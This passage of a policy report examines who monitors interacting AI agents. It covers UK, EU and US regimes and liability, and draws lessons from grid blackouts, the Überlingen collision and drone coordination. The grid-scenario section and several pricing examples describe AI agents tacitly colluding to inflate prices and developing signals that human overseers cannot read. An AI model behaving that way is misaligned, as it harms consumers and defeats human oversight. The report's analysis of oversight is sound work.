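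A separate regime already covers suppliers to financial firms. On 13 July 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority began to oversee "critical third parties", whose failure could disrupt many firms at once. The first four were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, although a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

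Designating the AI companies would still leave a gap in oversight, because the regulators oversee only the resilience of the services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regime would cover an outage that left fifty banks without customer service. It would not cover a model that led fifty banks' agents to sell the same bonds on the same morning, since the service would have worked as promised. The EU has a similar regime and had designated 19 technology suppliers by the time UK and EU regulators agreed to cooperate, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

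The bond sales would concern the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which has a statutory duty to identify, monitor and act on risks to the stability of the UK financial system. In November 2026, it examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings and the pressure on firms to find cash (reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). So one sector, finance, has a body that must watch the whole system. But because its duty concerns stability, the committee has no particular reason to notice that savers are losing a little interest.

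The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities internationally, published a draft set of 12 practices for financial firms in June 2026. They cover governance, the management of AI systems over their lifetime, cyber risk and outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB's work is not binding, according to its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In its reply to the consultation, the consultancy Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the practice on human oversight covers only how an institution monitors its own agents. It wanted the FSB to address what happens when an agent's action affects a consumer on the other side of a payment.

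### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, one of the first from any government. It is voluntary, and it recommends that organisations deploying agents limit in advance what an agent can reach, keep people accountable for it, test it before use and monitor it afterwards. It also recommends testing agents both individually and together. That is sound advice for a company with many agents of its own, but when those agents interact with other organisations' agents, the framework leaves each organisation to manage its own side and names no overseer across deployers.

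The US government has concentrated on standards. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, started an initiative on AI agents that supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research into security and identity. A standard way to identify agents would help anyone investigating an incident. But the institute's standards are voluntary, and it has no power to make deployers adopt them or hand over their logs. It does not supervise agents in use, and the initiative does not assign that job to anyone else.

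### When many reasonable acts add up to one harm

Even where no one has a duty to watch, someone might do so to avoid paying damages. That incentive is weak when many parties each contribute a little to the harm. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for a similar difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

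If two hundred sellers' agents keep prices 10% too high without any contact, a customer who sues for negligence must usually show that a particular seller failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Both are difficult to show. The price would hardly change without any one seller, so no single seller's conduct made the difference. To judge reasonable care, American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A seller would need its rivals' pricing data to detect the pattern, but they would refuse to share it, and sellers who did exchange it might break competition law. The burden is therefore very high, and under this test a seller who never looked has behaved reasonably.

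Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In 1980, California's supreme court heard a case brought by women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. But every manufacturer in that case was accused of selling a defective drug, and the only missing fact was whose pills had hurt whom, whereas with the two hundred agents, perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

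Competition law has the same difficulty. The main bans on price-fixing in the US and the EU require an agreement or some form of coordination between firms, and adapting independently to a rival's price is generally lawful. Some authorities can act without finding fault. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if the market's features harm competition. In Germany, petrol stations have to report their price changes to the competition authority almost immediately, but few other goods are subject to comparable reporting. Assad and colleagues used the petrol records to study pricing software.

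Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find a similar breakdown inside a single supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the user knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Some risks arise from how the parts interact and appear only once the system is running. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give the others a share according to their contribution, knowledge and control. That is workable for a bank and its suppliers because they have contracts with one another, which two hundred competing sellers do not.

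A claimant first has to know whose agent acted, so a person harmed by a stranger's agent may have nobody to sue. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could tell from their own records whose agent had acted.

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products it may connect to. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This gives the maker of an agent some reason to test it against other companies' systems. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as an inflated price. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

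Liability alone is unlikely to make a small deployer watch. In an invented example, the two hundred sellers together overcharge customers by $1 million, so an equal share is $5,000 each. If a claim has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, each seller expects to pay $500, so it would spend no more than that on watching, even if watching worked. Together the sellers expect to pay $100,000, which might fund a shared monitor, but none of them has much reason to organise one. A company that ran 53% of the agents and was liable in proportion would expect to pay $53,000, and it would already hold much of the data. Liability therefore has a better chance of working on a few very large providers of agents than on the firms and shoppers who use them.

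### Duties and gaps in December 2026

| Party | Duty to watch | Field of view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a highly capable model | EU: assess and reduce systemic risks; the voluntary code lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems | Its own tests and the traffic on its own service | Other developers' agents, and harms too small to count as systemic |
| Provider of a high-risk agent | EU: monitor performance and, where relevant, interaction with other AI systems; in practice from December 2027 | Its own product and what its customers report | Patterns across providers; most shopping and pricing agents fall outside |
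| Deployer | EU: monitor high-risk systems and keep logs, from December 2027; Singapore: voluntary guidance | Its own agents and its side of each exchange | The counterparty's side |
| Person using an agent privately | None under the AI Act | The result, and perhaps a log | Almost everything else |
| Large marketplace | EU: assess systemic risks yearly; elsewhere mostly its own policies | All activity on its own site | Lawful but inflated prices, and other websites |
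| Tool or directory operator | No general duty to examine how tools affect agents | Queries and listings | What agents do with the results |
| UK financial firm | Answer for its own services, including those that use AI | Its own systems, customers and suppliers | Patterns across firms |
| FCA | Supervise firms; Mills proposes AI-enabled monitoring across them | What firms report | General-purpose agents outside its remit, and continuous data |
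| UK regulators of critical suppliers | Oversee the resilience of designated services | Nine suppliers | Harm from a service that is working normally |
| Financial Policy Committee | Identify and monitor risks to UK financial stability | The financial system as a whole | Harms that do not threaten stability, and everything outside finance |
| US standards institute | None; it develops voluntary standards | What companies and researchers choose to share | Agents in use |

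## How do electricity grid operators keep watch over plants and lines they do not own?

Electricity companies faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Many companies own the power plants and lines of North America, but the equipment works as one system, and operators in each control room see mainly their own part. The industry responded by creating integrators, bodies that monitor a system across its independently owned parts and have a duty to keep the whole working. Integrators got binding rules only after two large blackouts, in 1965 and 2003.

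### Why someone has to see the whole grid

Power plants must produce electricity at the moment customers use it, except for what batteries and reservoirs can store. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles per second (50 in Europe), rises if plants produce too much and falls if they produce too little. Large deviations can damage turbines, and a very low frequency triggers equipment that cuts off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

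Owners also have little control over where their power goes. Current divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance (opposition to alternating current), regardless of contracts or property boundaries.

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts (MW) into a city, 300 MW each. Company A owns one line and company B owns the other two. If a tree knocks out A's line, the load on each of B's lines jumps to 450 MW almost at once, although B has done nothing. If each line can safely carry 500 MW, the city keeps its power. But losing a second line would put all 900 MW on the last one, which would also fail.

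Operators therefore follow the "N-1" rule: the grid must be able to survive the loss of any single line or plant. After a loss, they must rearrange the grid so that it could survive another. They had 30 minutes to do this at the time of *August 14th Blackout*, the 2004 report of a joint government inquiry by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. In the example, B cannot tell whether its own lines meet the rule unless it knows the state of A's.

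### The system operator and the reliability coordinator

A system operator balances electricity supply and demand within one area. It forecasts demand, tells plants how much to produce, and corrects any imbalance during the day. North America had about 140 such areas in 2003. Utilities ran many of them, and independent organisations ran some of the others. These organisations own no transmission lines and direct equipment that belongs to their members.

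A reliability coordinator watches a wider region, usually several of these areas, and manages emergencies that cross their borders. There were 18 coordinators in 2003. One organisation can both balance an area and coordinate it, as PJM, in the mid-Atlantic states, did with its original area. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinated 37 areas that other companies balanced.

Coordinators rely on two calculations. A "state estimator" combines live measurements from part of the grid with a model of the network to work out the voltages and flows everywhere else. "Contingency analysis" then removes one line or plant at a time from the model and calculates whether the remaining equipment would overload. If the model includes a line that has failed, the first calculation goes wrong, and any error carries over into the second.

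### What a coordinator can see, demand and order

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the rules for coordinators. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve these rules.

NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard on monitoring and analysis requires each coordinator to monitor equipment in its own region and in neighbouring ones. Each coordinator must have backup data links in its main control centre and test them at least every 90 days. If a test fails, the coordinator has two hours to start restoring the backup. The operators on duty must have the authority to approve planned maintenance of their monitoring tools, so that a technician cannot switch one off without their agreement. A rule in NERC's *Revisions to Viol. Risk Factors* also requires a separate monitor that warns operators when the alarm system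 fails.

Under the IRO-010 standard, the coordinator specifies the data it needs to plan, monitor and assess its region, and owners and operators must provide it. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards*, a 2026 notice, extends this duty to "category 2" generators, mostly solar, wind and battery plants that had been too small for the rules to cover.

The coordinator can also give orders. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard on responsibilities requires it to protect its region by acting directly or by issuing "Operating Instructions" to the companies that run plants, lines and local networks. A company may refuse only if it physically cannot carry out the instruction, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Losing money is not a ground for refusal, so a plant owner told to cut output by 200 MW when prices are high must do so unless, for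 example, the change would breach the turbine's operating limits. A company that cannot comply must inform the coordinator. Instructions are binding in normal conditions as well as emergencies, a change FERC had asked for.

Coordinators may also disagree about whether there is an emergency. NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* requires the one that identifies an emergency to draw up a plan, which the other affected coordinators must carry out even if they disagree, with similar exceptions for safety and law. This can waste some money and effort on a false alarm, but it prevents a coordinator that doubts a real emergency from blocking the response.

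Penalties depend partly on how dangerous the type of violation is and how badly the company broke the rule. A coordinator that tests its backup links after 100 days instead of 90 commits a violation of the lowest severity, but waiting more than 180 days is a violation of the highest. Disobeying an instruction without a valid reason always counts as severe. Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day in 2005, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement over a 2008 blackout.

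### How four control rooms missed a failing grid

Many of these rules address things that went wrong in Ohio on 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that at 15:05 the regional grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, but about an hour later the grid began to collapse.

FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the grid in northern Ohio, and MISO was its reliability coordinator. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the grid to the south, with PJM as its coordinator. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's major lines touched trees and shut down. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and after the second, the load on the third rose from about 82% of its normal rating to 120%.

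| Control room | What it lacked | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Alarms for changes on its own grid | 14:14 until operators recognised the problem at about 15:42 | It did not respond as three major lines failed |
| MISO | Regular, reliable results from its state estimator and contingency analysis | 12:15 to 16:04 | It could not warn FirstEnergy that one more failure would overload other lines |
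| MISO | Knowledge that the first line had failed | 15:05 until that evening | One of its monitoring tools still treated the line as working |
| AEP and PJM | Knowledge that the second line had failed at 15:32 | Still unaware when they began work on a remedy at 15:35 | They prepared a remedy that would have done little |

MISO's trouble began with a line whose status did not update automatically in its model. An analyst corrected the error by about 13:00, but he had switched off the trigger that ran the state estimator every five minutes and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. When colleagues restarted the estimator at about 14:40, it failed again because the model still included another line, in PJM's region, that had shut down at 14:02. MISO did not confirm that line's status with PJM until about 15:30.

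At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled without warning the operators. The computers running it then failed, and technicians restarted them at 15:08 without checking with the control room that the alarms worked. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Most of the missing information was available somewhere. FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate data to MISO and AEP all afternoon. MISO received signals that circuit breakers on the first line had opened, but its software did not register them as a line failure.

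People also tried to share what they knew by telephone. AEP called FirstEnergy at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a brief shutdown on a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and saw no problem. At 15:36 MISO called to discuss what would happen if FirstEnergy lost a line that had failed four minutes earlier. At 15:42 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant told FirstEnergy, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." At 15:56 FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was elsewhere, and one of them suggested that "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

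Deliberately cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron might have contained the damage. The task force modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW, out of a local demand of 6,715 MW, and concluded that cutting load before 15:41 would have saved the line whose failure set off the wider collapse. Nobody ordered the cuts, the line failed at 16:06, and the blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The task force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

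MISO's legal position was also weak because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that gave MISO authority over its members. The task force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway, but stronger authority would have achieved little that afternoon because MISO would still not have known about the first failed line or which customers to cut off. MISO and PJM also had no agreed procedure for handling a problem that one saw in the other's region.

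### From peer pressure to fines

NERC already had rules in 2003, but it could not fine anyone for breaking them. It found seven violations in the events leading up to the blackout. FirstEnergy committed four, MISO committed two, and MISO and PJM shared one.

The industry had founded NERC as a voluntary organisation in 1968, after the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. It relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and the members' shared interest in a working grid. The members voted on the standards, and some standards were vague as a result. Companies had no obligation to fix the deficiencies that audits found. NERC had no standard for keeping trees away from lines. FirstEnergy's tree-trimming was about average for the industry, so comparing the company with others would not have exposed the danger.

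NERC had wanted mandatory rules before the blackout, and a bill was already before Congress. In a press release quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, the task force recommended enforceable standards with penalties, and funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversees. Congress passed the law in July 2005. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in July 2006 and approved the first mandatory standard on coordinators' responsibilities in 2007.

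The US and Canadian grids are connected, so the arrangement also had to work across the border. Canadian authorities adopt and enforce the standards under their own laws. For example, Quebec's energy regulator adopted NERC's standard on coordinators' responsibilities in 2017, with an appendix that makes the regulator responsible for checking compliance.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

Mainland Spain has a single transmission system operator, Red Eléctrica, so it did not have Ohio's problem of neighbouring control rooms that each saw only part of the grid. It still lost all power on 28 April 2025, as did mainland Portugal. The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* and a companion article. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

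ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel the following March. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control, rapid drops in output and generators disconnecting. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, quotes the panel's finding that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon. The panel also found that the Iberian grid would still have lost synchronism with far more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. The UKERC paper rejects the popular explanation that Spain had too few of these generators.

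Grid operators control voltage partly through "reactive power", the part of the electrical flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields instead of doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. Many small solar and wind plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which means the reactive power they absorbed or supplied was a fixed proportion of their output, whatever the voltage.

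A solar plant that absorbs reactive power at a fixed power factor of 0.98 takes in about 20 megavolt-amperes of it when generating 100 MW. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10, even if the voltage is already too high and absorbing more would help lower it. If the plant disconnects to protect itself, it absorbs none. The voltage then rises further, which brings neighbouring plants closer to disconnecting too. The plants together make the overvoltage worse even though each one follows a reasonable setting.

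Some settings were also wrong. *ENTSO‑E Final Report on Iberian Blackout Issues 22 Fixes*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, describes a disconnection at a substation near Granada that removed about 335 MW before the voltage reached the legal threshold.

A central operator was therefore not enough. It had a limited view of small plants, and Digital Substation lists the visibility of distributed generation among the root causes. Ohio's operators had an hour to telephone one another, but nobody can diagnose a fault and instruct hundreds of plants in 90 seconds. The plants have to respond correctly on their own, so someone must set and check the rules for their behaviour in advance. According to Particle.news's summary, the panel's recommendations include voltage control that adjusts to conditions and a common European voltage limit of 420 kilovolts, compared with Spain's 435.

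However, the blackout is not a clean test of central control, because the panel's criticism of voltage control extends beyond small plants. Better preparation by the operator and the large power stations might also have prevented the collapse.

### A scenario with AI agents on the grid

Most automatic devices on the grid still follow fixed settings. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, consider what might happen if AI agents took over more of the work. They imagine a future grid and use existing research to reason about how it could fail, but do not experiment on a real one.

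In their scenario, agents in each home manage heating, batteries and solar panels. Other agents pool thousands of homes into "virtual power plants" that sell electricity, while agents at the grid operators forecast demand and relieve overloaded lines. The paper describes four ways in which these agents could cause harm together:

- **Herding.** A favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy. The price rises, other agents follow the trend, and news of the increase attracts still more buyers until the price crashes.
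- **Tacit collusion.** Competing sellers' agents learn to keep electricity prices up without any agreement, as the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment did. A shared software supplier could make this easier.
- **Chaotic markets.** Some agents follow trends, some bet against them and some create false trends to exploit the others, so that prices swing unpredictably.
- **Opaque communication.** Agents develop their own efficient signals for coordinating, which people cannot read. Operators then struggle to tell normal messages from an attack, and a small fault or a false signal could spread into a blackout.

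The evidence for these four is uneven. On collusion, Darius and colleagues cite a simulation by Paudel and Das in which competing charging stations for electric cars scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion. The path from opaque signals to a blackout is much more speculative. They cite separate studies for individual steps, but none shows the whole sequence. The scenario also assumes that agents will have considerable control over the grid, though Darius and colleagues acknowledge that the grid still depends mainly on human operators in control rooms.

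A reliability coordinator looks for overloaded lines, abnormal voltages and the next failure that the grid could not survive. It would have no alarm for sellers' agents keeping electricity prices 10% too high, because supply could still match demand and every line could stay within its limits. Whoever watches the market would have to find the overpricing.

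## How does air traffic control manage aircraft it does not own?

Two aircraft on a collision course may have less time than the 90 seconds Spain's power plants had to respond correctly, which was too little for a control room to help. Aviation therefore divides the work into stages. Flow managers limit traffic before take-off, controllers direct it minutes before a possible collision, and onboard equipment takes over in the last half-minute. Airlines own the aircraft and pilots fly them, so the arrangement depends on pilots knowing whose instruction to follow.

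Accidents shaped air traffic control, as they did the grid. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later the United States created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, Congress required airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* covers this history.

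### Three layers and who can overrule them

| Layer | Data | Time left | Who or what can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Flight plans, and the number of flights each control centre can handle | Mostly hours before take-off | Nobody on board, though some priority flights are exempt |
| Controllers | Radar, flight plans and radio reports | Minutes | The pilot, in an emergency or when the on-board equipment commands a manoeuvre |
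| On-board equipment | Replies from other aircraft's transponders | 15 to 35 seconds | The pilot, if obeying would endanger the aircraft; warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority |

Flow managers compare the number of flights planning to enter a sector, the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles, with the number it can take. In an invented example, a sector can take 40 flights an hour, and 46 plan to enter it, evenly spaced, between 10:00 and 11:00. The flow managers admit one every 90 seconds, in the order in which the flights had planned to arrive, so the last enters about nine minutes late. They subtract each flight's flying time to the sector from its new entry time to get a new take-off time, and the aircraft waits on the ground instead of circling. An airline that wants to avoid the delay can file a route around the sector.

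Under the usual standard, controllers keep cruising aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They plan several minutes ahead, according to Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 22*, so pilots who change course because of something on their cockpit display can upset a plan they know nothing about. The bulletin describes pilots who did this. Pilots must follow the controller's instructions unless the on-board equipment has commanded a manoeuvre.

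The main exception is an emergency, when the American rule, *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, lets a pilot depart from a clearance without asking first. A clearance is the controller's permission to fly a particular route and height. A pilot with smoke in the cabin can descend at once, but must tell the controller as soon as possible so that the controller can move other aircraft out of the way. If the controller gives the pilot priority, the control facility can ask for a detailed report within 48 hours.

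Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and height from the replies. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS alerts the crew to traffic when about 48 seconds remain, and at 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", a command to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent. The pilots should start to respond within five seconds.

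TCAS needs no radar or controller on the ground, so it still works when the ground system fails. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets global aviation standards, excludes such equipment when it calculates how safe air traffic control has to be. A control centre therefore cannot justify having fewer controllers on the grounds that aircraft carry TCAS.

### The collision over Überlingen

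On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing with two crew approached the same point at 36,000 feet, near the German town of Überlingen. Germany had delegated that airspace to the control centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened.

Only one controller was working in Zurich because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice the centre's managers had allowed for years. He was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus was taking up most of his attention. He did not know that maintenance that night had stopped his screen from displaying the usual alert for converging aircraft. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also down. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert more than two minutes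 before the collision but could not get through to Zurich, so, as in Ohio a year later, the people in charge lacked information that a neighbour had.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:57 | Both aircraft begin to descend |
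| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

TCAS's estimate of the danger was accurate. At 21:34:56 the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 miles a second, which left 35 seconds. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and it did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

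Either instruction could have prevented the collision if nobody had acted on the other. The Tupolev descended 1,110 feet, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Instead, the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. TCAS coordinated the aircraft with each other but had no link to air traffic control, so neither system could detect the contradiction. The controller could learn what TCAS had commanded only from a radio report.

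The TCAS software could reverse its commands if a crew flew the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two never met that condition because they descended at almost the same rate as they converged, less than 100 feet apart vertically.

### How the rule of precedence became clear

The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but it also described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could imply that the controller took priority. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". ICAO's clear warning against flying opposite to a command appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The Boeing crew's airline had based its training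 on clear FAA guidance.

US rules already allowed pilots to deviate from a clearance to follow TCAS, as set out in the FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995). But permission to deviate does not establish what a crew must do when the controller is giving the opposite order.

A near-collision in January 2001 had also been a warning. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS commanded it to climb, but its crew kept descending, while a DC-10 descended on its own TCAS command. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision with a last-moment manoeuvre that seriously injured nine people on the 747. Japan's recommendations to ICAO came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which includes another case of a controller contradicting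 TCAS, was still in preparation when the Überlingen collision happened.

In October 2002, BFU urged ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise. It argued that TCAS issues a command only when other protections have failed, when there is no time left to consult anyone. It added that the system made sense only if crews everywhere complied, because each command assumes that the other crew will follow its own. ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, which took effect that November.

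The current European rule, reproduced in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a command from the aircraft's collision avoidance system even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. Once a pilot reports the command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre. The controller resumes this duty after the crew reports that the aircraft has returned, or is returning, to its clearance.

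The rule still depends on crews following it. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes a study of radar recordings in which crews had followed only 55% of initial commands correctly after eight seconds. The other responses were too weak, excessive or in the wrong direction, so the figure does not mean that 45% of crews ignored TCAS. A weak response is also much less dangerous than an opposite one. Simulations suggest that the current TCAS logic cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 20, but the real benefit depends heavily on how crews respond.

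Controllers may also learn of a TCAS command late. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs. Some countries now send TCAS commands automatically to the controller's screen, as the BFU recommended, but ICAO has published no procedures for using that information. A later version of TCAS, required in Europe since 2015, can reverse its commands in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

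### An integrator above national services

A controller in Switzerland managed the German airspace over Überlingen. Such arrangements are common in Europe because busy routes cross borders every few minutes, while each country is sovereign over its own airspace. A flight from Athens to London may pass through the sectors of half a dozen national services, and a bottleneck in one can delay aircraft still on the ground in another.

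Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation with more than 40 member states, oversees the European air traffic network as a whole. The European Commission appointed it Network Manager in 2011 and later extended the appointment to 2029. Airlines send their flight plans to its central system, which checks and distributes them to the control centres along each route. National centres tell Eurocontrol how much traffic each sector can handle. Eurocontrol can therefore predict an overload that no single centre could foresee from its own records.

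When too many flights plan to enter a sector, the national centre and the Network Manager agree on a restriction. The Network Manager's computers then assign take-off slots to the flights affected, wherever they start. The tower at the departure airport has to get each aircraft off the ground between five minutes before its slot and ten minutes after it. Once a flight is in the air, national controllers direct it. (Eurocontrol also runs a control centre for high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, but under a separate agreement with those states.)

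Compared with a North American reliability coordinator, the Network Manager has a wide view but limited power. It cannot make a national service hire controllers or open another sector. It also depends on capacity figures from services that do not bear the full consequences of setting them low. If one country is short of controllers and halves a sector's capacity, airlines pay for the delays and neighbouring centres get the diverted traffic. The Network Manager can spread out the traffic and propose other routes, but the shortage remains until the national service deals with it.

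### Drones without a central controller

Small drones need a different arrangement because they fly low, often below radar coverage, and a city could have far more of them than controllers could talk to. The United States has developed a system in which private companies, known as service suppliers, manage drone flights and exchange plans with one another, even though they may compete for the same customers. Of the integrators described so far, this system is the closest to federated governance of AI agents, although that doesn't show it would suit them.

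The suppliers follow a 2021 standard from ASTM International, a standards organisation. Suppose supplier A wants to send a medicine delivery across a street where supplier B's customer is inspecting a roof:

1. A divides the route into blocks of airspace, each with a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time.
2. A queries a shared index for other plans in the area. The index shows that B has one and gives the address for requesting it, but does not hold the details.
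3. A requests the details from B and compares the two plans. They overlap from 10:04 to 10:06.
4. B's flight has the same priority and B registered it first, so A has to change its own plan. It delays the delivery until the inspection is over.
5. A registers the new plan with the index and includes a code proving that it has the latest version of every relevant plan. If B has changed its plan in the meantime, the code is out of date. The index rejects the registration, and A must check again.
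6. A sends its plan to any supplier that has asked for updates about that area.

The fifth step prevents two suppliers from claiming the same airspace at the same time. The index can be small because it only has to show who holds a relevant plan. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no equivalent, and took days to discover that they held records of the same incident. The suppliers still all depend on the index, so they run synchronised copies of it.

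Neither the FAA nor any supplier needs to see every flight, but the agency keeps authority over the airspace. It writes the rules, decides who may fly near airports, closes areas in an emergency and can ask suppliers for data. Its controllers still direct airliners. The EU has had rules for a similar system, called U-space, since 2023, and each member state decides where to use it.

NASA tested the idea in increasingly difficult settings from 2015, ending with flights over Reno and Corpus Christi in 2019. In July 2024 the FAA let two competing delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, fly in the same airspace near Dallas without observers on the ground. The companies exchanged flight plans to keep their drones apart. These projects showed that competitors can coordinate flights through a common standard, but they involved willing companies under close FAA supervision. They are weaker evidence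 of what would happen with dozens of suppliers, or with one that tried to keep rivals out by reserving more airspace than it needed. Exchanging plans also doesn't help drones avoid a helicopter, crane or other drone that is missing from the system.

The FAA plans to test flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders in the second phase of its BEYOND programme, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026).

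### The American rules still awaiting approval

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Part 108 covers the flights, and Part 146 covers the suppliers that check flight plans for conflicts and monitor whether drones keep to them. These suppliers, which the proposal calls automated data service providers, would need FAA certification. A drone operator could use a certified provider or obtain certification itself. Federal law would then back what is now largely a voluntary exchange, and the FAA could act against a provider that did the job badly.

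The FAA's Part 108 rules were not final on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July. The law gives the FAA until 7 December to issue it.

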